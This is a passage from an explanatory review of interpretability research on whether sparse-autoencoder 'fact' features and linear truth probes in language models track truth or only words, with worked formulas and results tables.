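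Ma and colleagues ran a second test on the context-dependent features. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, Google's language model, a feature's top tokens and examples of text that activated it, and had it guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that should still activate the feature, which counted if activation reached half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of real reasoning that should fail to activate the feature, which counted if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

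One feature in Gemma-3-4B, for example, was active on passages that split a calculation into parts. Gemini's hypothesis was that it detects words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text. The feature activated on "To pack the fragile china securely, I need to wrap the plates separately," but not on a paraphrase that calculated a length of time without those words. Of the 248 features tested this way in the main runs, Gemini classified none as genuine reasoning features and rejected 236 with high confidence.

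Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with the model's top three candidate features. Accuracy on two sets of hard questions never improved, and on one of them it fell from 37.9% to as low as 13.6%. They call the changes minimal in their abstract, which understates the largest drops.

### Why a sparsity penalty can favour the word

A model might represent something richer than a word and still end up with an autoencoder full of word detectors. Ma and colleagues explain how this could happen with a simplified model, in which an activation vector during reasoning is

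`h = a v₁ + b g`

v₁ is a direction that is present every time, such as the trace of a recurring word like "wait", and a is its strength. The random vector g contains everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, and it spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions. The average squared length of g is 1, so b sets its overall strength. All k directions are at right angles to each other.

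The model is generous to the autoencoder, which already has all k directions and only needs to choose its activations z. It chooses them to minimise

`‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁`

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, where the columns of W are the k directions. The second term is λ times the sum of the sizes of all the activations.

Because the directions are at right angles, the problem splits into k separate ones. If x is the amount of h along one direction, the best activation z for that direction minimises (x − z)² + λ|z|. For positive z, the slope of this expression is 2(z − x) + λ, which is zero when z = x − λ/2. The penalty therefore reduces each positive amount by λ/2, or to zero if the amount is smaller than λ/2. Negative amounts shrink towards zero in the same way.

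For the recurring word, this is a small loss, from a to a − λ/2. The varying part has the same total strength however many directions it covers, but its typical size in any one direction is b/√(k − 1). As k grows, more and more of these small amounts fall below λ/2 and disappear. The theorem puts a ceiling on the average squared size of what survives:

`b² √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)`

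For example, suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4. The activation for the recurring word drops from 1 to 0.8. If the varying part covers four directions, the exact formula in the proof gives a survival rate of about half, measured by squared size. With 100 directions the rate is about 1%, and with 400 it is less than a thousandth of one percent. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep only the K largest activations.

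The same thing could happen with "fact". Suppose a model represents truth through many small signals that differ between geography, arithmetic and celebrity gossip, while the word "fact" always produces the same strong signal. An autoencoder could then keep the signal for the word and lose almost all of the signals for truth, so its "fact" feature could fail every test in this section even if the model represents truth well.

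The theorem may not apply to truth. It describes autoencoders suppressing signals that are spread out, whereas linear truth probes are based on the assumption that a single direction carries much of the signal. If that is right, truth behaves like the recurring word in the theorem, and the autoencoder should keep it unless its strength is below λ/2. The argument therefore works only if truth is diffuse or faint, which the theorem can't show. Real autoencoders also learn their own directions during training, and could learn some that combine several of the small signals. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, which seems appropriate.

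### What injection leaves open

Injection shows that a word is enough to activate a feature, but it doesn't rule out other triggers. A feature could activate on "fact" and also, less strongly, on plain true sentences. Ma and colleagues' procedure would classify this feature as token-driven and leave it out of the second test, which was only for context-dependent features. In the eight-sentence experiment, the feature's response to truth would show up in the four sentences that say "case".

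*Feature Hedging* (2025) gives some reason to expect mixed features like this. It studies autoencoders that have fewer features than the signals they need to represent, and these can reduce their reconstruction error by blending signals that tend to occur together. In the simplest case, one feature has to represent two signals, and the second never appears without the first. Training then settles on a direction partway between the first signal alone and the two combined. The word "fact", confident framing and true claims are correlated in ordinary text, so a small autoencoder might blend them too.

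Ma and colleagues' criteria would reject a feature that mixes a cue with some aspect of reasoning, though they say their results don't rule out such features. Under these criteria, a genuine reasoning feature must not activate on other text merely because it contains the right phrases, and it must still activate when the reasoning is paraphrased. This standard makes sense for a claim to have found *the* truth feature, but it is too strict for testing whether a feature carries any information about truth. For that question, the size of each effect is more useful than a pass or fail.

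The search for counterexamples also has weaknesses. Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round, so it had up to 50 attempts to find three. Finding them shows that a feature makes mistakes, but not how often it makes them on text not written to fool it. The paper also reports no positive control, meaning a feature known to be genuine that passed the same test.

Some of the paraphrases are also questionable. One paraphrase for the "separately" feature contains the claim that multiplying large numbers "gets simpler with patterns like powers of ten", but no actual multiplication. If the reasoning is gone from the text, a reasoning feature should be inactive. Instructions for packing china are a borderline case in the other direction, since they do describe a plan. Truth is easier to test in this respect because "Paris is in Japan" is false under any paraphrase.

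*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) found features that were more robust to rewording. It selected features for personality traits by a similar comparison, then had a language model reword all 500 pairs of texts for each trait. The chosen features still met the original selection thresholds. The feature for conscientiousness was active on 349 of the reworded texts that expressed the trait and only 20 of the contrasting ones. For openness, the counts were 208 and 113, a much weaker separation. Ordinary rewording is an easier test than a search for the rewording that makes a feature fail. Still, the comparison method seems to find some features that detect more than words.

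### Paraphrase and translation

The obvious paraphrase test for a "fact" feature is to replace "it is a fact that" with "it is true that", "records show that" or nothing at all, but it is hard to know how much change to expect. Karne counted the features active on both a sentence and its paraphrase, and divided that by the number active on either. The average was 0.63, so even a harmless paraphrase changes many of the active features. A researcher should therefore write two groups of paraphrases that change the sentence by about the same amount, one that keeps the word "fact" and one that drops it. If the feature fails to activate much more often in the second group, it is probably responding to the word.

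Translation changes the spelling of nearly every word. In Karne's data, the same sentence in Serbian and Russian shared fewer features (an average of 0.50) than two paraphrases in one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports many features specific to one language, mostly in the middle to late layers, so staying active across translations is a real test. A feature that is active on an English sentence and its translations can't be detecting the letters f-a-c-t.

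The feature could still be detecting the word's meaning. A feature for the dictionary meaning of "fact" would also be active on "c'est un fait que Paris est au Japon", the French for "it is a fact that Paris is in Japan". To distinguish truth from word meaning, the researcher has to translate all eight sentences and check whether truth changes the feature's activation in each language, especially in sentences with no word for "fact".

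Features that many languages share can be quite shallow. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features active just before the answer in at least four of six languages. The most consistent ones responded to cues such as the punctuation between the reasoning and the answer, or the verb that introduces the answer ("is" in English, "ist" in German). Such features follow the structure of a response and would presumably be just as active before a wrong answer.

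A shared feature also doesn't necessarily affect the model's output. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for features in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 that are active when the model starts to translate. More than 20 appeared in every language setting used in the search, but nearly all had small or inconsistent effects when amplified or switched off. Only one in each model reliably changed translation quality.

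*Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses translation differently, by averaging a text's feature activations over English, French and Chinese. This should cancel whatever is specific to one language. But all three languages have a word for "fact", so averaging would leave the meaning of that word in place.

### Different senses of "fact"

One can also keep the spelling "fact" and vary its meaning, here in four sentences that all make the same false claim. "It is a fact that Paris is in Japan" presents the claim as established. "In fact, Paris is in Japan" corrects or strengthens an earlier remark, "Fun fact: Paris is in Japan" introduces trivia, and "According to a fact-check, Paris is in Japan" refers to a procedure. A feature for the spelling should be active in all four, as long as the model treats "fact" as a separate token in each.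 A feature that is active only on "fun fact" is tied to a genre. A feature that is inactive on "in fact" but active on the first and last sentences fits the assertion reading. The next step is then to remove the word "fact" and see whether the feature is still active.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether sparse autoencoders can separate the senses of a word, using 1,112 pairs of sentences and mostly GPT-2 small. The sentences in each pair share a word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. The paper checks whether the same feature is the most active one on that word in both sentences. Ideally, it would be if the word's meaning is the same in both, and not otherwise.

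In some clear cases, the autoencoders gave different meanings of a word different features. For "space", the top feature in a sentence about astronauts promoted "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", while the top feature in a sentence about a gap between teeth promoted "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". Autoencoders for deeper layers separated meanings better, with the improvement starting around the sixth of twelve layers. A "fact" feature from an early layer is therefore more likely to combine the word's different meanings, even if the model separates them in later layers.

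An autoencoder with random activations would score perfectly on keeping different meanings apart, because its top feature would nearly always change. Minegishi and colleagues therefore recommend also checking that the same meaning gets the same feature. They acknowledge that the most active feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. For "fact", it would be better to follow one chosen feature through all the sentences than to look only at whichever feature is most active in each.

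### When a feature is inactive for the wrong reason

All these tests treat inactivity as evidence. If a feature is inactive on "Paris is in France", that counts against the view that it tracks truth. But autoencoders sometimes learn general features that stay inactive on some of the cases they should cover. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), a feature for female names is active on every female name except "Lily", because "Lily" has its own feature. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

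They found a real case in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 is active on most tokens that begin with "s", but not on "short". Feature 1085 is active there instead, and its direction includes a small component of the "starts with S" direction. That component is only about a fifth as large as the one in feature 6510, but feature 1085 is about five times as active on "short", so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Switching off feature 1085 strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

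The sparsity penalty explains why this happens, because it increases with total activation. The word "short" always starts with "s", so the autoencoder can represent it with two active features or with one feature that contains both signals. Suppose the two signals are at right angles, each has strength 1, and every feature's direction has length 1. Two features have a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. A single combined feature has an activation of √2, or about 1.41, and reconstructs the vector equally well. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy autoencoder with four signals, and found it in every language model autoencoder they tested. Changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity didn't remove it. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it only counts cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature replaces it. Tian and colleagues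 found a related pattern, in which features in larger autoencoders responded less reliably to new examples of the same kind.

A truth feature could have similar gaps. Suppose an autoencoder has a feature for Paris being the capital of France, which is active almost only on true statements. That feature could absorb the truth signal and leave the general truth feature inactive on the sort of sentence that researchers like to test. Famous facts are the most likely to have their own features, so a good test should include less famous facts that the model still gets right.

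Anyone could also defend a failed truth feature by saying that another feature absorbed the signal, so that claim needs its own evidence. To get it, one could adapt Chanin and colleagues' method by finding true sentences on which the feature is inactive, looking for another active feature whose direction has a component along the truth direction, and checking that this component affects the model's output. This requires a truth direction that doesn't come from the autoencoder, and the usual source is a truth probe.

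## Classifiers trained on true and false statements

A truth probe is useful for judging a "fact" feature only if the probe itself tracks truth. Early probes probably didn't, but later researchers found directions that track truth much more reliably, at least on short, plain statements and in the right layers of the model.

### Early classifiers and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, guessed that a model that predicts text well should represent in some form whether a statement is true or false, because this affects what is likely to come next. "The sun orbits the Earth" may well be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by something about the other planets.

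To test this, they compiled 6,084 statements on six topics. For most topics, they built the statements from tables. A true statement paired an item with its own property ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), and a false one used the property from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They ran the statements through Meta's OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B and trained a small neural network on the activations. They always tested the network on a topic left out of its training data, so it couldn't succeed by memorising facts about a topic such as chemical elements.

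The classifier's average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The 71% is for the best of five layers in OPT-6.7b, and the last layer reached only 64%. The same classifier trained on vectors from BERT, an older language model, reached 54%. Comparing the probabilities that OPT-6.7b gave a statement after "It is true that" and after "It is false that" was 56% accurate. So the activations contained information that these simpler methods did not capture.

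Azaria and Mitchell's classifier may not have learned to detect truth. According to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that the classifier failed on statements containing "not". They concluded that it had learned a property that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

A classifier might detect close association instead of truth. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated even when a sentence denies the link. Azaria and Mitchell wrote false statements by giving an item a property from another row of the table, which usually has little to do with the item. A classifier that detected only association could therefore do well on all the topics built from tables, but it would get "Paris is not in France" wrong.

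### Separating true text from probable text

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed datasets to rule out such substitutes. The statements in each dataset follow a fixed template, as in "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Most datasets have a counterpart with "not" or the opposite comparison, and others join two statements with "and" or "or". The researchers tested three sizes of LLaMA-2 and read the activations at the full stop, because swapping activations near that point changed whether the model labelled a statement true.

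Their simplest probe needs no training procedure. It takes the average activation vector for true statements and subtracts the average for false ones:

`w = μ_true − μ_false`

Probes trained only on number comparisons, both "larger than" and "smaller than", scored above 95% on statements about Spanish vocabulary ("The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'") in the two bigger models. The two kinds of statement share almost no words, so the result is hard to explain by the vocabulary of the training sentences.

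Transfer depended on model size. True and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. In the smallest model, the most visible pattern was more superficial, with statements grouped by whether they contained a token such as "eighty".

A probe could also succeed by measuring how probable a statement is. Marks and Tegmark checked how closely truth tracks the log-probability the 70-billion-parameter model assigns to each statement.

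| Dataset | Correlation between truth and log-probability |
|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.85 |
| Spanish vocabulary | 0.95 |
| Locations of cities, negated | −0.63 |
| Spanish vocabulary, negated | −0.89 |

The sign reverses because the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that works on both plain and negated statements can't be measuring probability alone.

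Marks and Tegmark also trained probes directly on plausibility, using the "likely" dataset. Each of its 10,000 texts ends in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained on it did well on plain Spanish vocabulary, where true statements are also the probable ones. They did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverge.

This is decent evidence that large models separate true statements from false ones by more than plausibility. Marks and Tegmark concede that the evidence doesn't separate truth from common belief, the problem that Herrmann and Levinstein raise about well-settled claims. The templates also don't contain the word "fact", so the probes aren't detecting that word.

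### Why a probe can reverse on negated statements

Bürger and colleagues explained the trouble with "not" by splitting the truth signal in two. They approximate the activation vector at the end of a statement as

`a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P`

The vector μ is the average for statements of the same topic and polarity, where polarity means whether the statement is plain or negated. The number τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both plain and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones.

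The formula shows what happens to a probe trained only on plain statements. For those, p is 1, so the average true vector and the average false vector differ by 2(t_G + t_P). A difference-of-means probe therefore points along t_G + t_P. For negated statements the difference is 2(t_G − t_P), and the probe measures it as

`2 (t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2 (|t_G|² − |t_P|²)`

If t_G is longer than t_P, the result is positive and the probe still ranks true negated statements above false ones. If the two have the same length, true and false negated statements have the same average along the probe, so it can't separate them. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks the false ones above the true ones.

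Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions in layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, using the same kinds of statements as the earlier studies. t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 when plain and negated statements were pooled. On topics left out of training, t_G still scored close to 1 on both plain and negated statements, while t_P scored close to 1 on plain statements and close to 0 on negated ones. t_G also generalized to statements joined with "and" or "or" and to German translations, neither of which were in the training data. They found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA 2 families.

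The two main components of the truth signal account for only about 10% of the variation in the raw activations, even on statements chosen to differ in truth. Representing this signal may therefore do little to reduce the training loss of an autoencoder trained on ordinary text.

Activations also contain signals that correlate with truth only on some topics. After Bürger and colleagues removed t_G and t_P from the activations, they could still find a direction that separated true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. An autoencoder could have a feature for this narrower signal, and the feature would look like a truth feature if it were tested only on statements about cities.

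### Layers, harder tasks and instructions

Bürger and colleagues looked mainly at one layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later version of the same model. Probes trained on plain city statements were almost perfect on statements of that kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated city statements, they had an AUROC of about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but worked well in the middle layers. Testing only plain statements would have shown no difference between layer 4 and layer 16.

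Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation each of the two directions explains. If a direction's share reflects its squared length, the formula above predicts how a probe trained on plain statements will behave.

| Layer | Share for t_P | Share for t_G | Predicted result on negated statements | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 | reversed | AUROC near 0 |
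| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | little or no separation | poor separation in Llama 3 8B, according to Bürger and colleagues |
| 16 | smaller than t_G | larger than t_P | transfer | good transfer in the middle layers |

The match is good, although the logistic probes that Poulis and colleagues trained may not point exactly along a difference of means. Plausibly, early layers represent the association between "Paris" and "France", and later layers combine this with "not". Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions separating true from false city statements were opposite for plain and negated statements in early layers, then at right angles, and the same in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that Bürger and colleagues' two-dimensional picture captures a transition at around layer 12 rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth.

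Testing a "fact" feature therefore requires a truth direction from the same layer. In an early layer, even a perfect match with a probe trained on plain statements might only mean that the feature detects association. Neuronpedia's feature 84527, whose label is about factual confirmation, would make a better test case because it is in layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B. By that depth, at least in the Instruct version, the general truth direction explains more than the polarity-sensitive one.

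Even in the middle layers, probes don't always transfer. Poulis and colleagues wrote counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82 on new five-city lists, but one trained on two-city lists scored only 0.57 on them. The difficulty begins at three cities, probably because a model can judge a claim about two cities by checking each one, without counting.

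Arithmetic shows the same decline. Probes trained on equations with one operation did much worse on equations with two, and probes trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three. But transfer from hard tasks to easy ones could be excellent. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation arithmetic averaged 0.96 on statements that only required recalling where cities are.

These failures don't clearly count against a general truth direction. If the model hasn't calculated (37 + 15)/(12 − 8), a probe can't find a representation of whether the stated answer is correct, and Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse the model's own answers. The counting result is harder to dismiss, because the score of 0.82 shows that the activations contain some information about whether the count is right, and the probe from two-city lists mostly misses it.

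Adding instructions to the prompt also changes the truth directions that probes find. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then trained new probes at the end of the prompt. For simple city statements, the new truth directions were nearly at right angles to the old ones. Other wordings of the question gave directions similar to each other. The new probes also transferred better in some cases. For example, probes trained on two-operation arithmetic had a weak average score on city statements without the instructions and 0.96 with them.

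A control prompt with a meaningless opening of the same length, "Green table running bright", also moved the directions, but by less, and transfer was much the same as without any instruction. Another control, the question without "Answer:", left the directions close to the originals, so the question alone doesn't explain the shift.

After "Answer:", the probe may be reading the word that the model is about to output. Marks and Tegmark found something similar with a prompt that ended in "This statement is:". When late-layer activations at that position were multiplied by the output matrix, the result already favored tokens such as "true" and "TRUE". A feature could therefore match a truth direction learned there only because it promotes the answer "true". It is safer to compare a feature with the model's assessment of a statement by reading both at the end of the statement, before any request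 for a verdict.

### When superficial changes weaken the signal

Most of these tests train a probe on one kind of statement and apply it to another. When that fails, the probe may be at fault, since the model could still separate true from false in some other direction. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* avoids this problem by training and testing new probes on altered versions of the statements. If the new probes also do badly, the signal must be weaker or harder to read.

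The changes were typos, stray punctuation, negation, translation into French and Spanish, and "Yoda speak", which reorders sentences, as in "Much to learn, you still have". The researchers applied them to a simple true-false dataset derived from Azaria and Mitchell's work and to three sets of exam or quiz questions, including MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering dozens of subjects. They tested ten models with a linear probe, a small neural network and P(True), which prompts the model to judge whether a statement is true.

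To put the changes on a common scale, they measured each set of statements by perplexity. For a statement of N tokens,

`perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))`

A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. The researchers then fitted a straight line to AUROC against average perplexity, with one point for each version of a dataset. A negative slope means the classifiers separate true from false statements less well as the text becomes less familiar to the model.

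On the original true-false statements, all three methods scored at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. Scores fell as perplexity rose, with slopes of about −0.45 for both activation probes and −0.64 for P(True). Models differed greatly, as these slopes for the neural-network probe show:

| Model | True-false statements | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −5.30 |
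| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −1.66 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.29 |

These slopes are best used as a rough ranking. The paper calls them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't go below −1, so the units are unclear. The slopes also depend on how far perplexity rises. If perplexity stays fairly low for a large model across every version of a statement, the same drop in AUROC produces a steeper slope. This might partly explain why the 70-billion-parameter model looks so fragile.

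The paper's title describes the knowledge as brittle, and some evidence beyond the retrained probes supports this. P(True) also got worse, so the decline isn't limited to activation probes. When the researchers kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly on the benchmark, scores started higher but fell just as fast.

Still, a probe can fail on altered statements even when the model's knowledge is intact. The probes read only the final token, in the layer that had worked best on the unchanged statements. Yoda speak changes which word comes last, and stray punctuation may change where the model collects information about the sentence. Some of the changes may also destroy the claim, since five wrong characters in a short sentence can make a city's name unrecognizable. The researchers left out ordinary paraphrases because it is hard to generate ones that are unfamiliar enough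 and keep the meaning.

The study shows that the truth signal at the end of a statement often weakens when the text looks odd, though this effect is barely present in the two Gemma 3 models. The weaker signal doesn't show that the model has lost the fact. Negation, however, left the scores of the retrained activation probes unchanged. That fits Bürger and colleagues' account, in which true and false negated statements separate along a different direction from the one a probe learns from plain statements.

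A probe should therefore be tested on the same rewordings as the "fact" feature. If the feature stops activating on a sentence full of typos and a newly trained probe also fails there, the result does not show whether the feature tracks truth. If the probe still works, the feature's failure to activate is evidence that it does not track truth.

### How predicting text could produce a truth direction

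Azaria and Mitchell guessed that predicting text requires some notion of true and false. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a transformer small enough to show how that notion might arise. Each training example contained two subject-attribute pairs, either both correct or both random.

In the simplest version, the network has a single attention layer, which averages the tokens so far after multiplying each by a learned matrix. Training gives that matrix a neat structure. A subject such as "capital of France" adds a push towards its memorised attribute, "Paris", and subtracts its own input vector. An attribute does the opposite: it adds the input vector of the subject that it belongs to, and subtracts a push towards itself. Together, the first subject and attribute contribute

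`ζ = −α₁ e_x + α₂ e_s + β₁ u_g − β₂ u_y`

Here the input vectors are e_x for the subject in the text and e_s for the subject to which the attribute really belongs. The output vectors are u_g for the memorised attribute and u_y for the attribute in the text. All four coefficients are positive.

When the pair is correct, e_s equals e_x and u_g equals u_y, so the terms cancel. With all coefficients equal to 1, ζ is zero for a correct pair and has a squared length of 4 for a wrong pair, where nothing cancels. The length of ζ therefore shows whether the information stored in the network agrees with the input.

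The leftover points a different way for every wrong pair, so a difference in its size isn't yet a truth direction. Normalisation then divides the whole vector by its length. It also contains parts that are the same in every sequence, such as the one that marks the position. The vector is shorter after a correct pair, so dividing by its length leaves those shared parts larger. A straight line can then separate correct from incorrect pairs by the size of those parts. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no straight line could do so in this construction without normalisation. The rescaling also sharpens the prediction of the next attribute after a correct pair, which lowers the prediction error.

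A network must memorise facts before it can compare claims with them, and training happened in that order. In a version with 512 subjects, where 99% of the sequences were correct, the network memorised the subject-attribute pairs within about 1,000 batches. At that stage it predicted the memorised attribute with near certainty even in false sequences. True and false sequences became linearly separable quite suddenly, after around 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the network began to give the memorised attribute a lower probability in false sequences.

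Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same two phases in small but more standard transformers trained on English sentences about facts. They had paired the sentences so that both were true or both were false. The result shows that this pattern is enough to produce the two phases in natural language, but not that ordinary text contains enough of it. In Llama 3 8B, which was trained on ordinary text, the probability of the correct word was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. A model that had learned that falsehoods cluster would behave this way, but so would one that simply continues a run of wrong answers. Ravfogel and colleagues present the mechanism as one possible route to a truth direction and doubt that it is the only one.

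The model matters here mainly because it undermines the way people often frame the question, as a choice between tracking truth and tracking only word statistics. The network learned only from which tokens occur together, and its data had no words like "fact" and no difference in style between true and false sequences. It still developed a direction that separates true sequences from false ones, although "true" here meant only agreeing with the most frequent attribute.

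A feature that comes from word statistics may still track truth, depending on which pattern it follows. One feature might respond to the phrase "the fact that", while another might respond when a claim matches what the model has memorised, however the claim is worded. Both are statistical, but only the second resembles a representation of truth.

### Single features against probes

It is less clear whether a single autoencoder feature can do as well as a truth probe, because features have a mixed record as classifiers. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on more than 100 datasets. They chose conditions in which they expected features to help, such as few training examples or wrong labels. Features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently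 improve results.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, examined features in Gemma 2 for whether a question is answerable. Answerability resembles truth more closely, since it also depends on more than one word. Ordinary probes outperformed the features on data similar to the training data. On other datasets, both the features and the probes performed inconsistently, so neither can simply be used as the standard for judging the other.

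In an experiment on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, features selected as "truthful" picked the correct exam answer 56.1% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the model itself. Even these features missed some of the information the model could use to answer.

In all of this work, researchers picked features by how well they separated true statements from false ones. Someone who picks a feature because its label contains the word "fact" has less reason to expect it to track truth.

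### Comparing a "fact" feature with a truth direction

The quickest comparison is the cosine between the two vectors:

`cos(d, w) = d·w / (|d| |w|)`

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite ways. A trained probe reads activations, so its natural counterpart is the feature's row in W_enc. The difference between the average activations on true and false statements describes how activations change with truth, so it is better to compare it with the feature's direction, its column in W_dec.

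Confusing the direction a probe uses to read truth with the direction along which truth varies can make a perfect probe look poor. Marks and Tegmark point out that logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, may tilt the probe away from the direction along which truth varies to avoid interference from another feature. In a two-dimensional example, truth varies along (1, 0) and topic varies along (0.96, 0.28). A probe that ignores topic must be at right angles to the topic direction, so it points along (0.28, −0.96). It reads truth without error, but its cosine with the truth direction is only 0.28.

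Whether a cosine counts as low also depends on the number of dimensions. Vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, so the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 would be about six times that. But the best match among 16,384 random directions would reach 0.06 or 0.07 by chance, so a researcher who searches a whole autoencoder needs a stricter threshold than one who tests a single feature chosen in advance. Real activations aren't spread evenly over all directions, so the cosines of unrelated features from the same autoencoder make a better baseline than those of random vectors.

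There are other innocent reasons for a low cosine. The truth direction may come from plain statements only. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, a feature that points exactly along t_G has a cosine with t_G + t_P of

`|t_G| / √(|t_G|² + |t_P|²)`

With Poulis and colleagues' shares for layer 7, that is √(0.1/0.48), or about 0.46. An autoencoder might also divide truth among many features. If 100 features at right angles to each other contribute equally, each has a cosine of only 0.1 with their sum. Good truth directions can also differ greatly from each other, as the nearly perpendicular directions with and without "Answer:" show.

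A high cosine between a feature and a probe isn't decisive either. It shows at most that the feature tracks what the probe tracks, and a probe trained on plain statements in layer 7 would mostly track association.

Measuring the feature on labelled statements is more informative. The researcher records its value before the ReLU at the full stop of each statement, then computes the AUROC separately for the plain and negated statements on each topic. Pooling the two kinds would hide a reversal, since an AUROC of 1 on one set and 0 on the other can average to 0.5.

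| What the feature responds to | AUROC on plain statements | AUROC on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| the word "fact" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| claims presented as established | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| closely associated terms | near 1 | near 0 |
| probable text | above 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| truth | near 1 | near 1 |

The same test should be run on a truth probe from the same layer and on a probe trained on the "likely" dataset. Scores between these values need careful interpretation. Suppose a feature is active on 30% of true statements and never on false ones. The true statements that activate it outrank every false one, and the other 70% tie with the false ones. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. That looks mediocre, but every statement that activates the feature is true. It might be a truth feature with gaps caused by absorption, or a feature that covers a single subject, and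 the list of statements that activate it should help to show which.

If the feature fails but the truth probe succeeds, running the probe again on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activation vectors can help explain why. If the probe still works, the autoencoder has kept the information in its other features. If the probe fails, the reconstruction has lost the information, and no feature in that autoencoder could pass.

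The "fact" and "established" rows of the table are identical because labelled datasets like these consist of bare statements, with no mention of surveyors having confirmed them. A feature that scores 0.5 throughout doesn't track truth on these statements, but it could respond to a word or to the way a claim is presented.

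## True, or only presented as true?

To test the assertion reading, a researcher has to change how a sentence presents a claim without changing the claim. English has several ways to present a claim as established, whether or not it is true.

### Four ways to present a claim

Both sentences in each pair below contain the false claim that Paris is in Japan, but only the left-hand one presents it as fact.

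| Device | Treats the claim as established | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | "The fact that Paris is in Japan surprised them" | "The idea that Paris is in Japan surprised them" |
| Attribution | "Experts have confirmed that Paris is in Japan" | "Experts have asked whether Paris is in Japan" |
| Fiction | "In the atlas, Paris is in Japan" | "In the novel, Paris is in Japan" |
| Role-play | "Answer as an honest guide: Paris is in Japan" | "Answer as a dishonest guide: Paris is in Japan" |

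An assertion feature should be more active on the left. A truth feature should be inactive on both sides, and active on both when "France" replaces "Japan". The researcher should measure the feature's activity on the country's name, because by the full stop the model may be representing the whole sentence, and "The idea that Paris is in Japan surprised them" could well be true. As in the eight-sentence experiment, the researcher also needs sentences about Tokyo, so that each country appears in both true and false claims.

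Presuppositions allow another test because they remain when a sentence is negated. Someone who writes "The fact that Paris is in Japan didn't surprise them" still takes the claim for granted, while someone who writes "It is not a fact that Paris is in Japan" rejects it. A feature for the word "fact" should be active on both sentences, but an assertion feature should be active only on the first.

Fiction is harder, because "In the novel, Paris is in Japan" may accurately describe the novel. It helps to know how truth probes respond to fiction before counting a feature's activity on such a sentence as a mistake.

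### Truth within fiction

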